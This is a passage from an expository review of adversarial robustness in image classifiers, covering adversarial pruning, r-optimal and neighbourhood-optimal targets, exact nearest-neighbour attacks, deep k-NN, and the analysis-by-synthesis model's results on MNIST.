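Yang and colleagues tested the method on nine two-class datasets with four classifiers: one and three nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests. A decision tree labels an input by testing one feature at a time, and a random forest combines many such trees. They scaled all features to run from 0 to 1 and reduced each image to 25 numbers by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They then found the smallest L-infinity perturbation they could for each of 100 correctly classified test inputs and averaged the sizes.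 The table gives this average as a multiple of the undefended classifier's, with r = 0.3.

| Classifier | Adversarial training, range over datasets | Adversarial pruning, range over datasets |
|---|---|---|
| One nearest neighbour | 0.61 to 1.05 | 1.19 to 4.69 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 0.68 to 1.06 | 1.13 to 3.31 |
| Decision tree | 0.85 to 2.36 | 1.19 to 4.51 |
| Random forest | 0.87 to 1.19 | 1.04 to 3.59 |

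Adversarial training, which here meant adding adversarially perturbed copies of the training examples, often made the classifiers less robust. For the one-nearest-neighbour classifier, pruning did better than the 2018 algorithm on five datasets and equally well on the other four. Pruning also did better than robust splitting, a defence made for trees, on six of the nine datasets with single trees and on seven with forests.

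These multiples don't reflect the loss in accuracy, because they are calculated only from inputs that the classifier labels correctly. The next table shows both for one nearest neighbour.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Smallest perturbation before | Smallest perturbation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1v7 | 97.5% | 96.5% | 0.070 | 0.097 |
| Fashion-MNIST, dress / sandal | 100% | 98.0% | 0.075 | 0.089 |
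| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirt / shirt | 80.0% | 76.5% | 0.029 | 0.075 |
| Halfmoon | 92.0% | 84.0% | 0.058 | 0.161 |
| Fourclass | 100% | 75.0% | 0.090 | 0.278 |
| Diabetes | 69.5% | 66.0% | 0.035 | 0.164 |

The largest gain was on the diabetes data, where the pruned classifier was right 66% of the time, as often as a rule that gives everyone the same label. This is consistent with the theory, since the r-optimal classifier can be a constant rule when r is large, but such a rule is of little use for diagnosis. By Yang and colleagues' definition, r = 0.3 requires a gap of 0.6 between classes on features that only run from 0 to 1. A smaller r sometimes gave most of the benefit with a much smaller loss of accuracy. On Halfmoon, r = 0.1 raised the average perturbation to 0.151 and lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point.

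### Which methods reach the r-optimal classifier

Yang and colleagues argued that a classifier trained on pruned data should approximate the r-optimal one, but did not prove that it converges. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* supplied the proof. It covers methods that predict the sign of a weighted vote,

Σ wᵢ(x) yᵢ,

where the labels yᵢ are +1 or −1 and the weights depend only on the positions of the training examples. In a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, each of the k neighbours has weight 1/k. A kernel classifier gives every example a weight that falls with distance. A histogram gives equal weight to all examples in the input's cell.

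The paper calls a method r-consistent if, as the training set grows, its astuteness at any radius slightly below r reaches at least the best astuteness possible at r. If the classes are more than 2r apart, a method is r-consistent when the total weight of distant examples tends to zero even at the worst point an attacker can reach. This is enough because, if an attacker moves an input by less than r, all examples of the other class are still more than r away. They therefore have almost no weight, and the input's own class determines the vote. The classical condition for accuracy, from a 1977 theorem by Charles Stone, is weaker because it restricts the weights only at a random input.

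Nearest-neighbour classifiers meet the stronger condition whenever k/n tends to zero, even with k = 1. Kernel classifiers meet it if the kernel's width shrinks to zero and its weights fall faster than any inverse power of the distance, as the Gaussian kernel's do.

Histograms fail because they have no good way to label empty cells. Suppose two classes are equally common, with class +1 spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1/4 and class −1 over the interval from 1/2 to 1. With enough data, the histogram makes the gap from 1/4 to 1/2 a cell of its own. No example ever falls there, so the cell gets the default label, −1. An attacker with r = 0.1 can push any input between 0.15 and 0.25 into this cell. The histogram's astuteness is therefore 80%, although 100% is possible and its accuracy converges to that of the Bayes classifier.

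When classes overlap, the paper proves that adversarial pruning followed by a nearest-neighbour or kernel classifier is r-consistent under the same conditions on k and the kernel. A single neighbour is therefore enough after pruning, even where labels are uncertain. Without pruning, the robustness radius of any fixed-k classifier shrinks to zero in those regions.

In a small test on half-moon data without noise, the astuteness of one-nearest-neighbour approached 100% as the training set grew, while the histogram's approached 50%. With noise and pruning, astuteness was about 80% for one-nearest-neighbour and 70% for the histogram. The theorems don't give a rate of convergence, so a user can't work out from them how many examples are enough.

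### One radius for all inputs

The r-optimal classifier depends on a single radius r, chosen before training. Suppose the data form three tight clusters on a line, with label 0 at 0, label 1 at 1 and label 0 again at 11. At r = 2, a classifier can be both correct and robust on at most one of the first two clusters. At r = 0.4, it can be correct and robust on all three, but a classifier that switches from label 1 to label 0 at 10.5 also counts as optimal, although the cluster at 11 could withstand a perturbation of almost 5.

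Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, propose a target that needs no radius. Their neighbourhood-optimal classifier agrees with the Bayes classifier wherever data occur. Anywhere else, it gives the Bayes label of the nearest point where data can occur. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the parts of the data region with Bayes labels 1 and 0, then

g(x) = 1 if d(x, μ⁺) ≤ d(x, μ⁻), and g(x) = 0 otherwise.

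In the example, the nearest-point rule changes its label at 0.5 and at 6, so the robustness radius is 0.5 for the first two clusters and 5 for the third. The rule also removes the problem that Petersen and Zech found with data on a straight segment, because it places the boundary at a right angle to the segment, so the boundary can no longer tilt almost along it.

The neighbourhood-optimal classifier is as accurate as the Bayes classifier, and at each input it withstands any perturbation shorter than half the distance to the nearest data with the other Bayes label. Other classifiers with the same accuracy can be more robust at some inputs, but none is more robust at every input. If the two closest inputs with different Bayes labels are D apart, their robustness radii cannot add up to more than D, and the neighbourhood-optimal classifier gives each D/2.

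Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that k-nearest-neighbour classifiers converge to this target if k/n tends to zero and k grows faster than log n. The second condition is much weaker than the 2018 requirement of √(d n log n). For a million examples in one dimension, log n is about 14 and √(d n log n) is about 3,700.

They also show that k grows too slowly if it is proportional to log n, using an example where inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and η(x) = x. Where η is 1/2 + t for a small positive t, a vote of k neighbours is wrong with probability roughly e^(−2kt²), which equals n^(−2ct²) if k = c log n. The number of separate groups of k neighbours grows almost in proportion to n, so if 2ct² is less than 1, some of them will almost certainly vote wrongly. A larger c shrinks the range of inputs where this happens but does not eliminate it.

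Kernel classifiers also converge if their weights fall fast enough and the kernel narrows slowly enough, while histograms fail again because of their empty cells. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri compared two kernels on artificial data made of circles at different scales, with 20% of the labels flipped. Astuteness approached the maximum of 80% with an exponential kernel, which meets their conditions. A polynomial kernel violates the conditions, and with it only accuracy converged. Its astuteness was worse when they required robustness over larger regions. This is a rough check, since each of the three trials used only 20 test inputs.

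The neighbourhood-optimal classifier never gives up accuracy for robustness, so it is only as robust as a Bayes classifier can be on the same data. In the earlier example with a small but precise second feature, inputs can occur anywhere in the plane, so the neighbourhood-optimal and Bayes classifiers are identical. A perturbation of about 0.05 fools them at the class means. The r-optimal classifier is a better target for a user who cares most about perturbations of a known size.

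### Computing the smallest perturbation exactly

A one-nearest-neighbour classifier divides the space into cells, one for each training example. Each cell contains the points closer to its example than to any other. The robustness radius at an input is the distance from that input to the nearest cell with a different label. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, stated that an attacker can find the smallest perturbation by moving the input in a straight line towards each example of another class in turn. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, showed that this is wrong, because the nearest point of a cell may not lie on the line from the input to the cell's example.

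In the example used earlier to test the direct attack, moving the input straight towards the training example at (0, 1) changes the prediction after a distance of 0.32. Moving it perpendicular to the boundary between that example and the input's nearest neighbour changes the prediction after only 0.27.

For an input z with label 1 and a training example xⱼ with another label, the exact method looks for the shortest δ such that

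‖z + δ − xⱼ‖² ≤ ‖z + δ − xᵢ‖² for every training example xᵢ with label 1.

‖δ‖² cancels from both sides, so each condition is linear in δ and describes one side of a flat boundary. Minimising the length of δ under these conditions is a convex quadratic problem, which can be solved efficiently. The smallest minimum length over all examples xⱼ is the robustness radius.

Wang, Liu and colleagues call this a primal-dual approach because every such problem, the primal, has a companion problem, the dual, with the same optimal value. Any δ that meets the conditions for one xⱼ is a successful attack and gives an upper bound on the radius. Any permitted solution of the dual problems for all xⱼ gives a lower bound, which is a certificate. The simplest certificate uses the distance from z to the flat boundary halfway between xᵢ and xⱼ,

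(‖z − xⱼ‖² − ‖z − xᵢ‖²) / (2‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖).

An attacker who wants xⱼ to be the nearest neighbour has to cross all these boundaries, so the largest distance over the xᵢ is a lower bound on the perturbation needed for that xⱼ. The smallest of these bounds over all xⱼ is the certificate. It is never smaller than the bound (b − a)/2 from the previous section, because two examples at distances a and b from z are at most a + b apart.

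For each MNIST image, about 54,000 training images show other digits, and each of those gives a separate problem. The bounds rule out most of them in advance, leaving an average of 2.5 to solve. The table compares the exact result with the certificate and earlier attacks, using average L2 sizes over 100 correctly classified images.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 1.37 | 1.07 |
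| Exact smallest perturbation | 1.49 | 1.13 |
| Attack on a smooth substitute | 1.62 | 1.26 |
| Straight line to a nearby example of another class | 1.85 | 1.45 |
| Straight line to the mean of another class | 4.56 | 4.18 |

All the earlier attacks overestimated the robustness, by between 8% and a factor of more than three. Yang and colleagues developed a similar exact attack that also works for decision trees, and found larger errors under L-infinity. For MNIST 1v7, reduced to 25 dimensions, the smallest perturbation averaged 0.070, compared with 0.161 for the direct attack and 0.262 for the kernel substitute. The white-box tests of the 2018 algorithm used these two types of attack, so they probably overstated the robustness of both the algorithm and the methods it was compared with.

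With more neighbours, the number of regions grows roughly as n^k, so exact evaluation soon becomes impractical. For nine neighbours on the digits 0 and 8, Wang, Liu and colleagues could only show that the average smallest perturbation was between 2.18 and 3.79.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also compared one-nearest-neighbour with a small convolutional network under L-infinity perturbations of 0.1. The network was more accurate on unperturbed MNIST images, with 98.9% against 96.6%. Under attack, its accuracy fell to 18%, while the nearest-neighbour classifier kept 73%, which exact evaluation guarantees. On Fashion-MNIST, the nearest-neighbour classifier kept only 22% against the network's 18%, and was 14 points less accurate on unperturbed images. They do not mention training the network adversarially, so the comparison only shows an advantage over ordinary training. The adversarially trained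 networks of Mądry and colleagues had already kept a higher accuracy under attack on MNIST, though without a proof.

### Neighbours in a network's features

Some researchers measured the distance between inputs using a network's internal features instead of pixels. Papernot and McDaniel's deep k-nearest neighbours method finds an input's nearest training examples in the representation at every layer of a network and combines their labels. It also gives each prediction a credibility score by counting the neighbours whose labels differ from the prediction and comparing that count with those for a separate set of images. Adversarial examples should have low scores, so a user can reject them. Papernot and McDaniel tested the method with an adaptive attack, which mostly failed.

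That attack tried to make an input's first-layer representation match that of an image from another class. Sitawarin and Wagner realised that an attacker only needs most of the neighbours to come from the wrong class. To get a usable gradient, they replaced each neighbour's all-or-nothing vote with a smooth function of its distance.

They rebuilt the method for MNIST with 75 neighbours. Without an attacker, its accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.2% for the network alone and 95.7% for a nearest-neighbour vote on pixels. Under L-infinity perturbations of 0.2, its accuracy was 88.9% against the original attack and 17.4% against the new one. Under L2 perturbations averaging about 3.4, the figures were 50.0% and 0.6%. A few of the perturbed digits also looked like different digits to people, such as 4s whose tops had closed to resemble 9s.

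The average credibility score fell from 0.66 on clean images to 0.10 under the L-infinity attack, but only to 0.38 under the L2 attack with a fixed limit. Sitawarin and Wagner concluded that a threshold strict enough to catch their attacks would also reject many clean images.

Features alone offer little protection. In feature space, a nearest-neighbour vote withstands any movement shorter than (b − a)/2. If the network can turn a pixel change of size t into a feature change as large as Lt, the guaranteed radius in pixels is only (b − a)/(2L). L can be very large in an ordinary network, so the nearest-neighbour step is still vulnerable to small pixel changes.

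Better features might therefore help. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) suggests that features from adversarial training, or from training without labels, can give more robustness than an ordinary convolutional network. It also describes a system by Dubey and colleagues that searches more than a billion images for neighbours in feature space and averages the network's predictions for them. This improved robustness on ImageNet with reasonable accuracy. But in such systems the features have to provide much of the robustness, and the theorems about nearest neighbours don't show how to learn those features.

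### Pixel distance and dimension

Pixel distance is a poor measure of what a picture shows. If a vertical stroke one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall moves sideways by one pixel, 40 pixels change completely. The L2 distance is √40, or about 6.3, which is more than four times the average perturbation that fools one-nearest-neighbour on MNIST. A classifier that uses this distance therefore needs stored examples of each digit in many positions. The approach works badly for varied photographs even without an attacker, and Wang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one-nearest-neighbour has poor accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

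High dimension makes this worse because irrelevant variation adds up. Suppose that two classes have centres 2 apart and that every coordinate has independent normal noise of standard deviation 0.1. The best boundary lies halfway between the centres, 1 from each. A nearest-neighbour classifier with one stored example per class puts its boundary halfway between those two examples. In three dimensions, a typical input is about 0.99 from this boundary. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the two examples are about 8.1 apart, mostly because of noise, and a typical input is only about 0.25 from the boundary, so about three quarters of the robustness is lost even though the class centres are still 2 apart. Storing more examples helps only slowly in so many dimensions.

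Adversarial pruning cannot correct this. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* reports that almost all CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are much farther apart than the 0.062 that pruning requires at the usual attack size. Pruning would therefore remove almost nothing and leave ordinary one-nearest-neighbour. If the classes themselves are that far apart, the 2020 theorem guarantees that this classifier becomes both accurate and robust as the training set grows. The proof covers nearly all of the data with small balls and requires a training point in each one, but the number of balls can grow exponentially with the dimension.

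Yang and colleagues reduced their images to 25 dimensions, partly because non-parametric methods normally work with low-dimensional data. They then perturbed those 25 numbers, so their tests do not show how the classifiers would respond to an attacker who can change every pixel.

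## How does analysis by synthesis classify a digit, and how robust was it?

Schott and colleagues trained ten neural networks, each of which can generate images of one digit in a continuous range of styles. Their classifier, analysis by synthesis (ABS), searches for the image closest to the input that each network can generate, then picks the digit with the best match. A nearest-neighbour classifier compares the input with stored examples instead. In their 2018 tests on MNIST, ABS withstood larger L2 perturbations than any of the other models, but L-infinity perturbations of 0.3 reduced its accuracy to 8%.

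Earlier defences such as DefenseGAN and PixelDefend also used generative models. In these systems, a generative model replaces the input with a similar, more natural-looking image, and an ordinary classifier then labels the replacement. Schott and colleagues note that these defences had not proved effective. Many adversarial examples already look like normal images, and the classifier is as vulnerable as before. ABS labels the input directly from the scores of its ten generative models, without a separate classifier.

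### Variational autoencoders and the evidence lower bound

Each of the ten models is a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The decoder turns a short list of numbers, the latent vector z, into an image G(z). The encoder estimates which latent vectors could have produced a given image. In ABS the latent vector has eight numbers, while an MNIST image has 784 pixels.

The decoder defines a probability distribution over images. To sample from it, we draw z from a standard normal distribution p(z), decode it into G(z), and add independent normal noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel. The likelihood of an image x is therefore

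p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz.

This integral runs over all latent vectors, and nearly all of them decode to images that look nothing like x, so estimating it with random draws from p(z) would take far too many draws. The encoder helps by supplying a distribution q(z | x) concentrated on the latent vectors that matter. Multiplying and dividing by q turns the integral into an average over draws from q:

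log p(x) = log E_q[ p(x | z) p(z) / q(z | x) ].

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. If the ratio in the brackets is 1 for half of the draws and 0.01 for the other half, for example, the logarithm of the average is −0.68 and the average logarithm is −2.30. Moving the logarithm inside the average therefore gives a lower bound:

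log p(x) ≥ E_q[ log p(x | z) ] − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ).

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Its first term is high when the decoder can reproduce the image from the encoder's latent vectors. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another. It lowers the bound when the encoder produces latent vectors that are unusual under p(z). Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to raise the ELBO on the training images.

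The bound equals the true log-likelihood only if q matches the true distribution of z given x. Otherwise it is too low, and the gap can differ between classes. For example, an image might have a log-likelihood of −100 as a 4 and −102 as a 9. If the bound is too low by 5 for the 4 and by 1 for the 9, the scores are −105 and −103, and the classifier picks 9, the less likely digit. Even with perfect decoders, ranking classes by their ELBO gives the Bayes classifier only if the gaps are small or similar.

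### From ten scores to a label

Schott and colleagues trained each autoencoder on the images of a single digit. To classify a new image, ABS takes three steps:

1. For each digit, it decodes 8,000 random latent vectors and keeps the one with the best score.
2. It improves this latent vector with 50 gradient steps.
3. It compares the ten final scores and picks the digit with the highest.

Classifying one image therefore means decoding 80,000 candidates and taking 500 gradient steps. The score for digit y is

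ℓ_y(x) = max over z of [ −‖x − G_y(z)‖² / (2σ²) − ‖z‖² / 2 ] + constant.

This is the ELBO with two simplifications. The first replaces the encoder's distribution with a normal distribution of fixed width around a single z, which reduces the divergence to ‖z‖²/2 plus a constant. The second replaces the average reconstruction error over random draws with the error at that z, so the score is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound. The formula leaves out the class probabilities p(y), which makes little difference because the ten digits are about equally common.

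The search replaces the encoder at test time because the encoder is an ordinary neural network, which small changes to the input can fool. An attacker could slightly change a picture of a 4 so that the encoder for 4s returns a poor latent vector. The decoder would then reconstruct the picture poorly, and the correct class would get a low score even though a good reconstruction exists. A search that uses only the decoder prevents this attack if it finds the best latent vector.

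ABS converts the scores into probabilities with a modified softmax,

P(y | x) = (e^(αℓ_y) + η) / Σ_c (e^(αℓ_c) + η).

An ordinary softmax can give one class a probability near 1 even if all ten scores are extremely low, because only the differences between scores affect the result. ABS prevents this by adding a small constant η to each class's e^(αℓ) before normalising. Suppose that e^(αℓ) is negligible for nine digits. If it is 80η for the tenth, that digit gets a probability of 81/90, or 90%. If it is only η, the digit gets 2/11, or 18%, and as it falls towards zero, all ten probabilities approach 10%. Schott and colleagues chose η so that the median confidence on normal test images was 90%, and they report that ABS, unlike ordinary networks, did not give confident labels to noise. The constant does not affect astuteness, because adding the same number to every class leaves their order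 unchanged.

They built a second version, Binary ABS, for images that are almost black and white. It uses the same trained networks but first sets every pixel below 0.5 to 0 and every other pixel to 1. It also multiplies each digit's score by a factor between 0.96 and 1.06, which they chose to improve accuracy on the training set. Bayes' rule has no such factors, so Binary ABS is a generative classifier with a small discriminative correction.

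### Nearest neighbours among drawn images

With normal pixel noise, the main part of the score is the squared distance between the input and its best reconstruction. If we ignore the prior term ‖z‖²/2, ABS picks the digit y with the smallest

d_y(x) = min over z of ‖x − G_y(z)‖.

This is a one-nearest-neighbour rule in which the stored examples of each digit are all the images its decoder can generate. These images form a curved surface of at most eight dimensions in the 784-dimensional space of images.

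The guarantee for nearest neighbours therefore also applies here: no perturbation smaller than half the difference between the two distances can change the label. For example, if the closest 4 that the model can generate is at distance 2 from an input, and the closest image of any other digit is at distance 6, changing the label takes a perturbation of at least (6 − 2)/2 = 2.

Drawn images have two advantages over stored ones. A decoder can learn to shift or slant a stroke smoothly, so a 4 may have a close match even in a position that no training image shows. The decoder also tends to average out pixel noise, which it can't predict from eight numbers. With stored images, noise in thousands of pixels can bring the boundary much closer to the inputs, as in the earlier example with two noisy classes.

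ABS assumes the same noise level σ for all ten digits, as in the symmetric datasets of Richardson and Weiss, where the Bayes classifier was robust. With unequal noise, the Bayes classifier can be fragile. Some of the robustness of ABS may therefore come from this assumption, even if real digits have unequal noise. In that case, a model that matched the true distribution more closely could be less robust.

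### A lower bound on the robustness radius

Schott and colleagues extended the distance argument to include the prior term. Let z* be the best latent vector for the correct digit y, let a = ‖x − G_y(z*)‖ be the distance to the corresponding reconstruction, and let d_c be the distance to the closest image that the decoder for another digit c can draw. After a perturbation of size t, two facts hold:

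- The decoder for y can still use z*, at a distance of at most a + t, so the best score for y is at least −(a + t)²/(2σ²) − ‖z*‖²/2.
- Every image from the decoder for c is at least d_c − t away, and the prior term can't be positive, so the best score for c is at most −(d_c − t)²/(2σ²).

The label is safe as long as the first value is larger than the second. The t² terms cancel, which leaves

t < (d_c − a)/2 − σ²‖z*‖² / (2(d_c + a)).

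The smallest such value over the nine other digits is the bound for the image. The 2018 preprint has a missing square and a reversed sign in this step, apparently by mistake. The first part is the nearest-neighbour guarantee, and the second is the reduction due to the prior term. With distances of 2 and 6 and a typical ‖z*‖² of 8, the reduction is 0.5 if σ = 1 and about 0.05 if σ = 0.3. The bound is conservative because it assumes that one perturbation can point directly away from the correct reconstruction and directly towards the wrong one. These directions usually differ, and Schott and colleagues note that accounting for this might give a tighter bound.

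The bound is guaranteed to hold only if d_c is the true minimum distance. If the search misses the best image of a rival digit, d_c comes out too large and so does the bound. Suppose again that a = 2, and that the search finds a rival image at distance 6 but the decoder could produce one at distance 3. Ignoring the prior term, the calculated bound is 2, but the guaranteed radius is 0.5.

Schott and colleagues argue that their search generally comes very close to the global minimum, because the latent space is smooth and has few dimensions. But 8,000 points in eight dimensions is only about three per dimension, and nobody has proved that a gradient search from the best of them finds the minimum. Repeating the optimisation with ten random seeds changed the average bound by less than 1%. This is encouraging, but the runs would also agree if they all missed the same image.

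A missed minimum can also change the classifier's label, even when the perturbation is within the bound, if the search fails to find a good reconstruction of the correct digit. This is possible because the proof assumes that ABS searches perfectly.

### How they attacked it

Schott and colleagues ran many attacks on each model and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. They acknowledge that the search inside ABS hides its gradient and might give it an unfair advantage, so they used several ways around it:

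- They estimated gradients numerically, by changing one pixel at a time and measuring how the output responded. They then gave these estimates to standard gradient attacks, including projected gradient descent and DeepFool, which repeatedly steps to where a flat approximation of the boundary would be.
- They made adversarial examples for other models and scaled the perturbations until they also fooled ABS.
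- They ran the Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted label. It starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original.
- They designed the Pointwise Attack to change few pixels. It turns random pixels black or white until the label changes, and then restores them one by one as long as the image remains misclassified.
- They designed the Latent Descent attack specifically for ABS.

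Latent Descent uses the encoders to find the most likely wrong digit and reconstructs the input as that digit. It then moves the input 1% of the way towards the reconstruction and repeats these steps until the label changes. Finally, it searches the line between the result and the original image for a smaller perturbation.

This attack probably has the same flaw as the one that moves an input straight towards a training example of another class, because the shortest way across the boundary is in the direction from the correct reconstruction to the wrong one. The formula for the score supports this. If z* is the best latent vector, the gradient of ℓ_y with respect to the input is simply

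(G_y(z*) − x) / σ²,

because a small change to an optimal z* has no first-order effect on the score. The direction that most increases a rival's lead is then G_c − G_y, the difference between the two reconstructions, while Latent Descent follows G_c − x. So an attacker with a reliable search can obtain a gradient without differentiating through it. Numerical estimates approximate the same gradient, but they need hundreds of searches for every step, and small errors in these searches can make them inaccurate.

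The table gives the median L2 size of successful perturbations for some of the attacks. If a model mislabels an image before any attack, the perturbation size for that image is 0. The adversarially trained network is the MNIST model that Mądry and colleagues released.

| Attack | ABS | Binary ABS | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from other models | 4.6 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Pointwise Attack | 4.8 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
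| Projected gradient descent, estimated gradients | 3.1 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Latent Descent | 2.7 | 2.6 | not applicable |
| Boundary Attack | 2.6 | 6.0 | 1.4 |
| DeepFool, estimated gradients | 2.4 | 1.4 | 5.1 |
| Smallest from any attack | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

DeepFool with estimated gradients was the strongest single attack on ABS, ahead of the attack designed specifically for ABS. Gradient attacks greatly overestimated the robustness of the adversarially trained network. Projected gradient descent with exact gradients needed a median perturbation of 4.8, more than three times the 1.4 that the Boundary Attack found. The robustness of ABS could also be overestimated, since a stronger attack might find smaller perturbations.

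For the nearest-neighbour classifier, which is related to ABS, the best attack on each image gave a median L2 perturbation of 1.5. The exact method of Wang, Liu and colleagues later found an average of 1.49 on 100 MNIST images. These are different statistics on different samples, but they suggest that the combined attacks came close to the smallest perturbations for that classifier. This is only indirect evidence about ABS, which is harder to attack because of its search.

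### Robustness on MNIST

The next two tables show the results for all six models, with and without binarisation where both versions exist. The first gives the median size of the smallest successful perturbation.

| Model | L2 | L-infinity | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.1 | 0.08 | 9 |
| Ordinary network, binarised | 0.9 | 0.34 | 11 |
| Nearest neighbour | 1.5 | 0.19 | 10 |
| Adversarially trained network | 1.4 | 0.34 | 4 |
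| Binary ABS | 1.3 | 0.44 | 36 |
| ABS | 2.3 | 0.23 | 22 |

The second gives accuracy without an attacker and under perturbations up to a fixed size.

| Model | No attack | L2 of 1.5 | L-infinity of 0.3 | L0 of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Ordinary network, binarised | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 53% | 22% | 34% |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
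| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |

The L0 figures for ABS and Binary ABS are best read as approximate, because they come from the 2018 preprint and Schott and colleagues revised them in a later version. Schott and colleagues still conclude in the published abstract that the adversarially trained network is less robust to L0 perturbations than undefended networks.

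ABS was clearly the most robust against L2 attacks. Without an attack, it was about as accurate as the ordinary network, while the nearest-neighbour classifier made three times as many errors. ABS's accuracy may be slightly overstated, because Schott and colleagues chose the number of latent dimensions to reach 99% on the test images.

ABS is much weaker under L-infinity perturbations because they can change every pixel at once. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a perturbation with an L2 size of 0.3 × 28 = 8.4, far above the 2.3 that fooled ABS on a typical image. L-infinity perturbations are most effective when the reconstructions of two digits differ by a little in many pixels. Suppose an input matches the correct reconstruction exactly and both reconstructions stay fixed. If the wrong one differs by 1 in each of 25 pixels, or by 0.5 in each of 100 pixels, its L2 distance from the input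 is 5 either way, so a classifier based on L2 distance gives the same result for both. The attacker needs an L2 perturbation of 2.5 in both cases, but an L-infinity perturbation of 0.5 in the first and only 0.25 in the second.

The adversarially trained network has the opposite weakness. It usually withstands changes of 0.3 to every pixel, but it has little protection against larger changes to a few pixels. The median adversarial perturbation was 1.4 when measured by L2 and four pixels when measured by L0. Changing four pixels by 0.7 each, for example, has an L2 size of only 1.4 but exceeds the L-infinity limit the network was trained for.

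Much of the L-infinity robustness of Binary ABS comes from binarisation, which removes small changes to black or white pixels, as does a similar step that Schmidt and colleagues tested. At a size limit of 0.3, an ordinary network kept 64% accuracy with the same rounding step and 0% without it. The adversarially trained network does better than Binary ABS at 0.3, the size used in its training, but Schott and colleagues found that a limit of 0.35 would strongly favour Binary ABS.

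Rounding also makes the model less robust to L2 perturbations, because it can turn a small change in a grey pixel into a change from black to white. Flipping a completely black pixel takes a change of 0.5, so an L2 perturbation of size 1.3 can flip only about seven such pixels. The median L0 attack on Binary ABS changed 36 pixels. Either the L2 attacks mostly flipped grey pixels at the edges of strokes, which takes less change, or the L0 attack missed much smaller sets of pixels that would have worked.

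### The gap between the bound and the attacks

The lower bound for L2 averaged 0.69 for ABS, while the median perturbation from the attacks was 2.3. A mean and a median are not directly comparable, but the gap is large, and the true robustness radius of a typical image could lie anywhere within it. Since no bound is negative, an average of 0.69 means that at most 0.69/1.5, or 46%, of the images can have a bound of at least 1.5. Accuracy under attacks of this size was 80%, so for at least a third of the test images, the only evidence of robustness at 1.5 is that the attacks failed.

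Schott and colleagues compare the 0.69 with an average guarantee of 0.48 that Hein and Andriushchenko reached in 2017 for a network with similar accuracy. The value for ABS is higher but relies on the search finding the global minimum. The average for Binary ABS was 0.60, which is harder to interpret because the derivation assumes that small changes to the input have small effects on the distances, and rounding breaks that assumption for grey pixels.

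They derived a bound for L-infinity perturbations in the same way. An attacker can reduce the reconstruction error separately in every pixel, so this bound has no simple formula, and they searched for the perturbation size at which the two scores could become equal. The median bound was 0.06, about a quarter of the 0.23 that the attacks found.

### When the attacker can choose the type of perturbation

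Neither version of ABS is robust to all three kinds of perturbation. An attacker who can use either an L2 perturbation of 1.5 or an L-infinity perturbation of 0.3 would reduce the accuracy of ABS to at most 8% and that of Binary ABS to at most 39%. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) rates ABS above adversarial training against L0 and L2 attacks but calls its L-infinity robustness very low. It also notes that Binary ABS works only for greyscale images.

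In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) compared both versions of ABS with a stronger competitor, networks trained against several attacks at once. They reused the figures of Schott and colleagues, which they treated as upper bounds on ABS's robustness, and did not attack ABS again, so the comparison adds no new evidence about ABS itself.

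The competing method is a form of adversarial training. At each step of the attack, it computes one candidate step for each type of perturbation and keeps the one that raises the loss most. The resulting MNIST network kept 58.4% accuracy against an attacker who could choose between an L-infinity size of 0.3, an L2 size of 2.0 and an L1 size of 10, where L1 is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. This is well above the upper limits of 8% and 39% for the two versions of ABS, even though ABS was tested with a smaller L2 size of 1.5. Simpler ways of combining the attacks reached at most 42.1%.

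Combining ABS and Binary ABS would not necessarily help. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) point out that a combination of two classifiers, each robust to one type of perturbation, may be robust to neither. They also constructed an artificial task in which no classifier can do better than guessing, on average, against both L-infinity and L1 attacks.

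In this task, one strong feature usually matches the label, +1 or −1, and each of many weak features is only slightly correlated with it. A small L-infinity perturbation can shift all the weak features at once and reverse their combined evidence, but it barely changes the strong feature. An L1 perturbation of size 2 can flip the strong feature but has little effect when spread over the weak ones. A classifier is therefore vulnerable to L1 attacks if it relies on the strong feature and to L-infinity attacks if it relies on the weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh caution that such distributions are much simpler than real data. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that a digit classifier can't combine the strengths of ABS and Binary ABS.

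Their experiments support the earlier finding that L2 gradient attacks overestimated the robustness of the adversarially trained network. They found that training against L-infinity attacks on MNIST can hide the gradients that other types of attack need. A network they trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together appeared robust to L1 and L2 perturbations, but its accuracy fell to 52% when they added attacks that need no gradient. ABS avoids this particular problem because its training involves no attacks.

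### Cost and the first test on CIFAR-10

ABS needs a separate autoencoder and a separate search for every class. With the same settings, classifying one photograph into ImageNet's 1,000 classes would require decoding eight million images and taking 50,000 gradient steps. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that the simple version does not scale efficiently to more classes or more complex data, and suggest using faster and better generative models.

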